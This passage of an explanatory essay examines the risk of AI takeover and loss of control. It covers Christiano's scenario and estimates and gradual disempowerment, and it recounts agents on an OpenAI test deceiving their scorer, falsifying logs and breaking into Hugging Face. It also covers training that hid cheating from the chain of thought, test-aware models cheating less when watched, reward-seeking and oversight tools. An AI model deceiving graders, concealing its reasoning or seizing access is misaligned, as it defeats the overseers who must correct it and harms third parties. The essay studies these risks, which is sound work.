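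Zuckerberg's proposed remedy is to give everyone superintelligence. In an August essay that Giella quotes, he wrote that it would be more productive to think about AI's dangers in terms of "the right balance of power", and objected to keeping AI safe by concentrating power in a few hands. If each person's AI did what that person wanted, wide distribution could prevent any one company from ruling everyone else. But if training had given the model an unintended goal, every copy would have that goal, and distributing them would give them more access to the world.

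### Christiano's scenario

Christiano, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI and worked on AI safety for the US government, expects the danger to begin inside a lab. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the first Toronto lecture's definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the American military.

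*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how people might lose control. First, AI automates the research that improves it, and its abilities rise very quickly. Then a large group of agents inside the AI company stops following instructions and gains effective control of the company, in a much bigger version of this year's hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents copy themselves to computers outside the company. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and finally overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks this could happen within six to twelve months, but stresses that the timing is very uncertain.

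The last steps of the argument are the easiest to doubt. Billions of copies of an AI system would need a vast number of chips, and people own the chips, supply the electricity and repair the machines, so someone could cut the power. Christiano answers that an AI system wouldn't have to face a united humanity. According to Gibbs, he argued that it could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power, so they might not agree to support the shutdown.

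Christiano has given several probabilities for the danger. Those below come from the interview with Patel and from remarks quoted in Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*.

| Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover within a year, if labs go at full speed | Significantly more than 10% |
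| Misaligned AI ends normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Maybe 20% |
| AI takeover, if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can | "Something like a coin flip" |

The 20 per cent estimate is higher than the first estimate partly because it includes harm that falls short of a takeover. The 50-50 estimate depends on how people build AI and doesn't give a date by which the outcome would occur.

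Much of the difference between high and low estimates of takeover risk comes from how soon people expect superintelligence. Christiano gives it a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a 10 per cent risk of takeover implies that superintelligence, once it existed, would take over at least 30 per cent of the time (0.10 ÷ 0.33). Someone who accepted that 30 per cent but gave superintelligence only a 3 per cent chance of arriving this year would put the risk of takeover at about 1 per cent. Erdil estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, which with the same 30 per cent would give a risk of 3 to 6 per cent over that period.

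The 30 per cent reflects Christiano's judgement of the available methods and cannot be calculated from data. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that removing the flaws models exploit for reward, and building better graders, will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The labs hope AI will find a better approach during the intelligence explosion, which means relying on AI systems for a solution before anyone knows whether they are trustworthy.

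Wilkins objects that Christiano's position on OpenAI's board undermines the warning, since someone who believed it would be trying to shut the company down. Christiano has at least not hidden these views from the company. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that when Christiano joined the board in September, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Whether he should serve on the board is a separate question from whether the estimates are right.

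Christiano thinks frontier labs protect their research secrets and model weights too poorly to keep them from a foreign government. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Suppose a lab noticed during an intelligence explosion that its models were becoming uncontrollable. If China had already stolen them, it could continue even if the lab stopped, so the lab or the US government might decide not to stop. Christiano therefore wants labs to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can keep such secrets. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "they should stop that right now". In Toronto he described slowing down as "not training GPT-7" while developers build better safeguards.

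Someone who thinks a takeover within a year is very unlikely could still accept part of this. Better security would be useful even if superintelligence were twenty years away, because it would preserve the option of stopping later. The pause would be much harder to justify if superintelligence were that far away.

### Handing control over

Christiano's scenario depends on AI systems acting against people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control without a rebellion by AI systems.

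One argument that people would lose control starts from the fact that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak, since a government that mistreats its soldiers may lose them. If AI does the work and polices the streets, and the companies that run it pay the taxes, a government has less need to keep its citizens content. People might still vote, but companies that no longer depended on them could pay for lobbying and shape the news they read. Losing influence in one part of society makes it harder to defend in the others.

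Competition drives companies to hand control to AI. For example, two delivery companies might use the same AI system. One requires a manager to approve every change of route and price, which takes a day, and the other lets the system act within seconds. The cautious company loses customers until it drops the rule. Five years later, the managers who knew how to do the work have left, and the system's decisions depend on thousands of decisions made by suppliers' AI systems. The company could have reversed any single step cheaply, but reversing all of them would now put it out of business.

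Alignment offers little protection here, because what each company or government wants from its own system conflicts with what people would choose together. The systems don't need to break into anything, because people give them access. People can't correct this because they would lose too much by taking decisions back from the systems, and eventually because nobody understands those decisions well enough.

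One objection is that a law could require human approval at every company, so that no company would be at a disadvantage for being careful. Similar laws, such as limits on how long lorry drivers may work, have survived competition. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect much of people's future work to be directing and supervising AI. Legal requirements are a weaker remedy between countries, because a state that required human approval in its army or AI labs might fall behind one that didn't. A handover is therefore easier to prevent in the economy than where governments see themselves as rivals.

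The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks that even perfect alignment wouldn't be enough to keep people in control. In *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create*, Aguirre writes that meaningful human control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre argues that a superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for people to exercise this control, even if it wished them well. Uuk and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable. Both could be right in their own terms, since a system might always obey an order to stop while the people entitled to give that order no longer understood enough to know when they should.

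The two routes could also combine. *On visions of a good future for humanity* raises the possibility that people first give up some control voluntarily and the change then suddenly becomes permanent and coercive. Widespread delegation would make it easier for AI systems to seize control, because they would already be running much of what they would otherwise have to capture.

### The premises still missing

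Gowers has not settled on a probability of extinction, and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view. He wrote in October that he had long worried more about climate change, and that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. His case for taking the danger seriously rests on the stakes. With over eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That is a good reason to study the problem even if the AI doomsday arguments are wrong, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

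The argument that AI's success in mathematics will lead to AI seizing control depends on four further premises. The first is that AI will become similarly capable at hacking, strategy and AI research. The second is that training will leave at least one such system with goals that conflict with people's. The third is that the system will be given, or will take, enough access to act on those goals, and the fourth is that people will notice too late or fail to act together to stop it. The argument that people will hand over control replaces the premise about training with one about competition. It assumes that companies and governments will keep delegating important decisions, even when people would collectively prefer them not to, until they can't take those decisions back. Loss of control follows from either set of premises, but the proofs of 2026 support only the premise about ability, and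 only in part.

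## How have present AI systems behaved?

Existing AI systems provide some evidence on whether training produces conflicting goals and whether people notice in time. In February 2026, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio concluded in the International AI Safety Report that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control, but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Five months later, AI agents looking for such a loophole broke into another company's systems.

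### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work in its own sandbox, a computer environment isolated from the internet and from the other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards against hacking.

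Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed there.

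Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to produce answers the automated scorer would accept. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended method, so they set out to deceive it. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents gave up their chance of passing to run experiments for the group. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agent that started the message board handed its work to a better-resourced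 successor as its own computing budget ran down.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for material that might reveal how the scorer worked. About 700 of them took part, and the attack reached the company's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its server processes, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that they reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database. Hugging Face found no sign that an unauthorised software change had gone out to users.

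Nobody stopped the attack while it was happening. By the morning of 12 July many agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs. The others had found little that would help them fool the scorer, and activity faded. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July. The next day it informed Hugging Face and began containment.

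OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but advised there was no need to stop. In early July agents overloaded the internal service, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. The company closed the holes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day.

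The agents were able to break into a well-defended company, and they took access that nobody had given them. They sought that access as a means to a passing score, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. The incident was far from a strict loss of control because the agents were eventually corrected, though late. But it showed that agents trying only to pass a test can do serious harm before anyone notices.

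### A rare accident or a trained habit?

The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI launched. But of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack gathered pace, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. These agents weren't typical, because most had found the board while looking for a way to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues found from the agents' written reasoning that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer built on the investigators' data, counts at least 20 agents that asked themselves whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating, and three that considered warning a human. None is known to have warned one, though at least one agent refused to take part.

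OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how to trick the scorer. The second motive is more worrying because developers rely on automated scorers to supervise and train their models.

OpenAI called the incident an outlier that required "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that rarely give up, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. It found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions customers get. In preliminary tests, a second model that OpenAI uses to review risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI has since promised stronger security, monitoring, alignment training and incident response.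 Outside testers later found gaps in its monitoring of internal agents, and the company has since extended that monitoring.

The circumstances in July were unusual, but the word "outlier" needs qualification because training had already strengthened the habits that the agents displayed. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and so did probing of computer systems that the task didn't involve. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

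The hundredfold reduction is good news for customers, but it is less relevant to the danger Christiano describes, which begins inside a lab, where staff may run new models without the protections customers get. Better security controls may not be enough there either. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that such controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

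### What a model's reasoning reveals

The investigators could explain the agents' motives because the agents had written them down. At least 20 per cent showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small successful falsifications. Yet the agents discussed the deception openly in their reasoning, which they didn't seem interested in disguising. Developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading this reasoning, called the chain of thought, but that works only if a model keeps mentioning what it is doing wrong.

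Google found by accident that training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to whether it is cheating. In a small training run that contributed to no released model, Google had let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

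Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of work at the start of training and 126 in a similar batch at the end. Someone who relied on reading its reasoning to detect them would have found about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, and would have concluded that cheating had fallen by about a tenth when it had risen by about a quarter. The number of hidden shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

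In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the model's thoughts, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it in the other run. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model, but it is reasonable to expect the effect elsewhere because a model can avoid a penalty for admitting a shortcut by not admitting it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

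A confession in a model's reasoning is therefore good evidence that it cheated, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that it didn't. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

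Google also tested whether Gemini 4 Argon would sabotage safety monitoring when tempted, and it didn't. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading. The first result is reassuring if the model would behave the same way outside a test, since sabotage of this kind would matter a great deal in a takeover.

### Do newer models behave better?

In tests published in December 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated much less than their rivals. In each of the 25 scenarios, an agent could score well by taking an illegitimate shortcut. In one, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's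 Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

A low rate can still mean many failures when a lab runs thousands of agents. If the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes had faced temptations like Gray Swan's and cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, about 80 of them would have cheated.

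Developers publish their own safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results can show. It also acknowledged that Astra sometimes attempts to evade human oversight, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

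*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that OpenAI released Sol and Astra less than two months apart and may have trained them in similar ways, so Astra could share Sol's faults. This evidence is circumstantial, and the Gray Swan score for Astra's successor suggests that OpenAI has made real progress in reducing cheating.

Models' awareness that they are being tested is a more serious problem for all these results. Just after Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, peralice gave it a task with a tempting shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The experiment compared the ordinary instructions with a version that began by explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

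| Model | Cheating rate without the sentence | Cheating rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less under both conditions, so some of the improvement may be real. But a developer who tested Fable 5.2 only in settings it recognised as tests would see a cheating rate of about 7 per cent, while users might see one closer to 34 per cent. These figures come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

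On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. Some of Fable's cheating was hard to spot because it described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. The grader flagged these solutions, but they looked honest until they were checked more closely.

Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested may not help much. OpenAI found that by the end of capabilities-focused training, a model's reasoning about how people might be evaluating it could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment test.

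### Does misbehaviour grow with capability?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, studied how one model changed during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) tests whether a model does what its user or developer wants, or whatever it believes will earn a reward. A model that seeks reward might behave perfectly until it concludes that nobody is grading it.

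Researchers trained two copies of the model on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses that style in 70 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the "grader gap" is 40 percentage points. The test needs two copies because reading about a coding style might make a model use it more often, regardless of who is said to prefer it.

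Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the model's preferences among other authorities changed much less. The model's honesty also came to depend more on what it thought the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Its belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

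This is good evidence that reinforcement learning aimed at capability can make a model more likely to pursue rewards. It doesn't show that capability itself is the cause, because the later versions had both more ability and more practice at earning rewards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* points to flaws in the training tasks as part of the problem. In its four games with built-in loopholes, models often learned to exploit them without being told to. InternetUA mentions an August study in which Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

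The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. In an older experiment by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, models had to beat a chess program that was too strong for them. The early reasoning model o1-preview tried to cheat in 36 per cent of its games, while its more capable successor o3 successfully cheated in 88 per cent (Ward, 2026, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*). In the Gray Swan results, however, two of the most capable public models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are among those that cheat least.

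Further training can explain part of this difference. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in fields outside the training, and the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. So reinforcement learning can make a model more or less inclined to cheat, depending on what developers reward. But low cheating rates alone can't rule out a possibility raised in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, that visible misbehaviour is declining because models are getting better at doing what they believe their graders want.

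A new model can also be more dangerous than the last one while misbehaving less often. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model to date and also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it fails, and people trust it with more important work. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the last one but each failure does ten times as much damage, the expected damage is five times as great.

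## Can people oversee results they do not understand?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to deceive an automated scorer. Mathematics has proof checkers, which are much harder to deceive. A proof checker lets people confirm that a proof is correct even if they could not have found it and cannot follow it. If similar checks existed for everything a superintelligence might do, people would have a much better chance of keeping control of it.

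### How a proof checker works

To use a proof checker, a person or an AI model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, where every symbol has one exact meaning. A small trusted program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules of logic.

A simple example is the claim that two even numbers always add up to an even number. A number n is even if n = 2 × k for some whole number k.

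| Line of the proof | Reason the kernel tests |
|---|---|
| a = 2 × k | a is even, by assumption |
| b = 2 × m | b is even, by assumption |
| a + b = 2 × k + 2 × m | Substitution from the first two lines |
| a + b = 2 × (k + m) | The rule that x × y + x × z = x × (y + z) |
| a + b is even | The definition, with k + m as the whole number |

If the fourth line had ended in 2 × (k × m), no rule would have allowed the step from the third line, and the kernel would have rejected the proof, however plausible the argument sounded.

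An accepted proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms, but the definitions may not mean what people think. If an author carelessly let k and m be fractions, every whole number would count as even, including 3, because 3 = 2 × 1.5. All five lines would still pass, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers.

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard gives an example of the opposite mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem says that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that forgets to exclude zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous because the statement can still be proved.

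Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and compare it with the claim. Buzzard found that, of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that this code did so. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

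Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. So even in mathematics, people sometimes rely on AI to tell them what it has proved.

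### Checking the Riemann proof

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check. It takes up a few lines of Lean, and experts had added it to Mathlib, the standard library, before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Levent Alpöge's proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the experts' work.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four requirements: the statement must be correct, the 17 million lines must compile, the theorem proved must be exactly the one in Mathlib, and the proof must be valid. Volunteers used two independent tools to compare the theorems. They then ran several kernels, written by different authors in different programming languages, on an inert copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

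One of those kernels accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to the table of results in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Maier reports that the prose version Alpöge drafted with Claude exceeded 250,000 pages. Someone who read 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it.

These checks are only as reliable as the kernels that perform them. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's kernel, and people began to worry that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to, but he took the worry seriously enough to build con-leche, a new checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Claude wrote the program and the proof under his supervision, and Lean's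 official kernel checked the proof.

A bug in the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, could still make Con-leche go wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Breitner therefore used AI to produce a second version in another programming language, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. A false proof would have had to get past all of these programs, so the Lean community's "full confidence" seems justified.

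### Correct but unexplained

Two days after the announcement, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. In July, Terence Tao had described this situation in a talk covered by the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*. Tao said mathematicians could now have 100,000-line proofs that a computer can verify but "no one understands", perhaps not even the people who prompted the AI.

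In Tao's view, finding and verifying a proof are only the first stages of solving a problem. Mathematicians still have to explain the proof, persuade others that it is worth using, and eventually put it in textbooks. Engineers and physicists learn mathematics from textbooks rather than the latest journals, so a proof that nobody can explain may never help them.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) distinguish between formalizing a proof people already accept and formalizing one they cannot follow. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had written a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Avigad and colleagues think this code probably has little lasting value, because the theorem already had a proof and nobody seriously doubted it. The Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof mattered much more, because the prose version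 was mostly incomprehensible and people needed another way to tell whether it was right.

People's understanding may catch up with AI's results. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* argues that people have always coped with complexity by inventing better abstractions, which is how universities can teach undergraduates quantum mechanics. AI could compress its own findings in the same way, even if people no longer follow every step. The Riemann proof offers some early support for this, since mathematicians have already cut it to 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length. A shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, but people can at least study one of that length.

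A delay in understanding a theorem about prime numbers does little harm, but such delays matter more when people have to decide whether to act on something AI has found.

### The fusion plant

Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, considers such a decision in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), a guest essay on Tao's blog. He imagines that an AI system designs a one-terawatt fusion power plant, which would produce about as much electricity as a thousand large nuclear reactors. The design relies on principles no human had thought of, and robots are ready to build the plant.

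Nobody would have decades of experience running similar plants to draw confidence from. People would need to know how the plant contains failures, where its stored energy goes when it shuts down and whether its materials will behave as expected. Sahai wants communities of people to understand why the design works before anyone approves it.

A proof checker would help, but Sahai points out that "a theorem can only exist within a model". For example, a proof might show that the reactor wall holds as long as the metal keeps a certain strength. If years of radiation weaken the metal below that strength, the wall can fail even though the theorem is still true. Similarly, OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid can blow up under the Navier–Stokes equations, but real water is made of molecules, and the equations stop describing it before anything becomes infinite.

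Sahai wants people to study the model behind a guarantee, the evidence for that model and the remaining uncertainty, rather than redo work that AI does more reliably, including proofs. Sahai proposes a "deployable intellectual reserve" of mathematically trained people for this work, with many research groups each spending a term or a year on one set of AI-produced ideas. Letting AI settle these questions too would leave enormous decisions resting on reasons that no human community understands, though Sahai calls it a serious position.

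A weakness of the proposal is that the groups would learn the new ideas with AI's help. If the system that designed the plant also explains it, its explanation could hide a flaw and still convince the whole group. People would need evidence from another source, such as experiments or a separately trained model.

### When errors become rare

Sahai concedes that human involvement does not automatically improve a technical decision. One reason is that people tend to stop checking carefully when they almost never find anything wrong. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each decision an AI system makes. If one decision in ten is wrong, the reviewer finds an error about every 100 minutes. If the system improves until one in 10,000 is wrong, finding an error takes about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right 99.99 per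 cent of the time, so a manager would struggle to distinguish them from a careful one.

It makes sense to stop checking for mistakes that do little harm, such as a wrong refund, but preventing one disaster at a fusion plant would be well worth a year of work. Organisations can also keep reviewers alert by planting errors for them to find, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray displays.

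A record of good behavior is less reassuring if the system might behave well only while people are watching. People who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning may also miss more of the reasoning that matters. According to Huxiu, OpenAI research from November found that as models get better at predicting text, they can do more complex reasoning without writing it down.

### An expert at every control point

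Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026) that people must stay in charge wherever AI could affect something important. Loh observes that no intelligent species has ever given up control of its future to a much less capable one. Older software followed instructions that people had written, but nobody can read a frontier model's intentions from its artificial neurons. Loh concludes that an expert in the relevant field must make the decisions at every control point, from banking to drinking water.

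Loh therefore predicts that AI would create far more control points than there are experts to staff them, and that those without an expert would eventually fail. AI companies would then slow down to the pace of the people who can oversee their systems, either voluntarily or because disasters forced them to.

If a country starts with 100 control points and 100 experts, and each year the control points double while the number of experts grows by 5 per cent, after five years it will have 3,200 control points and about 128 experts, or one expert for every 25 control points. AI tools might let each expert cover more, but Sahai answers that understanding takes time and that there is a limit to how much people can do. An expert who covers 25 control points would also have to let AI decide which ones need attention.

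Loh's observation about species is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people are the only species vastly more capable than the others, and no other animal designed people or trained them to be helpful. Loh also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. The baby has control because its mother cares about it, and developers hope alignment will give AI systems a similar concern for people.

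AI also wouldn't necessarily slow down. A bank that can't find an expert might run its system without one, and if the system works well for years, its competitors will do the same. Disasters would force a change only if people recognised the cause and could still do something about it, and a gradual handover of control might involve no disaster. Loh's argument is therefore stronger as advice to AI companies than as a prediction of their behaviour.

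Besides being present at a control point, an overseer needs to recognise the danger and have the authority to act. OpenAI's staff received an alert before the attack on Hugging Face but saw no need to stop the test.

### Proving that software works

AI's mathematical skill could make oversight easier. Software, like a theorem, can come with a proof, which shows that the program meets a written specification for every possible input. Even a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3 × 10^38, which is too many for any computer to test, but a proof can cover them all in a few lines.

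Proofs of this kind used to take too much labour for most software. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines. In October, Clark (2026) described in *Import AI 478* how the AI safety startup Resolution produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in a week, for an estimated $135,000. Con-leche shows that AI can also produce such proofs for a useful program without making it slow. De Moura reports that Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

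Labs could use the same approach on the software that confines their models. A proof that a sandbox has no route to the internet would rule out a class of escapes, including ones nobody had thought to test. But the proof would cover only what was in the specification. A sandbox that provably blocked the internet could still have let the Hugging Face attackers leave each other messages on a shared internal service.

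Resolution's work was meant to help with alignment theory. The company had AI agents, working from a 112-page plan, formalise a theorem of geometry called the resolution of singularities. The theorem bears on the loss landscape, in which each setting of a model's parameters is a point on a map, the model's error is the height of the ground, and training moves downhill. Resolution hopes that the shape of the valleys will help explain how a trained model behaves on inputs it has never seen, which is what developers most need to know about a model that behaves well in tests. The resulting library has already helped the company extend the theory, but any practical use in alignment is still a hope.

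### Can anyone define "harmless"?

More ambitious proposals aim to guarantee that the AI system itself is safe. The non-profit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) wants developers to specify safety properties in advance and build systems whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment. It argues that testing can find failures but can't rule out important kinds of failure.

RESI's founders include cryptographers, and cryptography is an example of what they have in mind. "Secret" was a vague word until cryptographers defined it precisely with a game, in which an attacker picks two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one and has to guess which it is. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance. With that definition, cryptographers could design encryption methods and prove, under certain assumptions, that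 the methods met it.

One objection is that nobody can yet write "harmless" as a formal specification. A specification might say that the system never causes a person's death, but some patients will die whatever a medical AI recommends, so it would have to define "causes". A system that never answers would meet this specification but be useless. Requiring the system to do no more harm than it would by doing nothing means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. People also disagree about what counts as harm, whereas mathematicians already agreed on what the Hodge conjecture meant and still needed thousands of lines to formalise it.

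RESI accepts much of this, since it treats precise definitions as part of the research and also aims to establish which guarantees are impossible. Narrower properties are more promising. A developer could try to prove that a system can't alter its own logs, or that its chips lose power within a second of a stop command. Such guarantees could help people control a system with bad goals, though they would not make those goals good.

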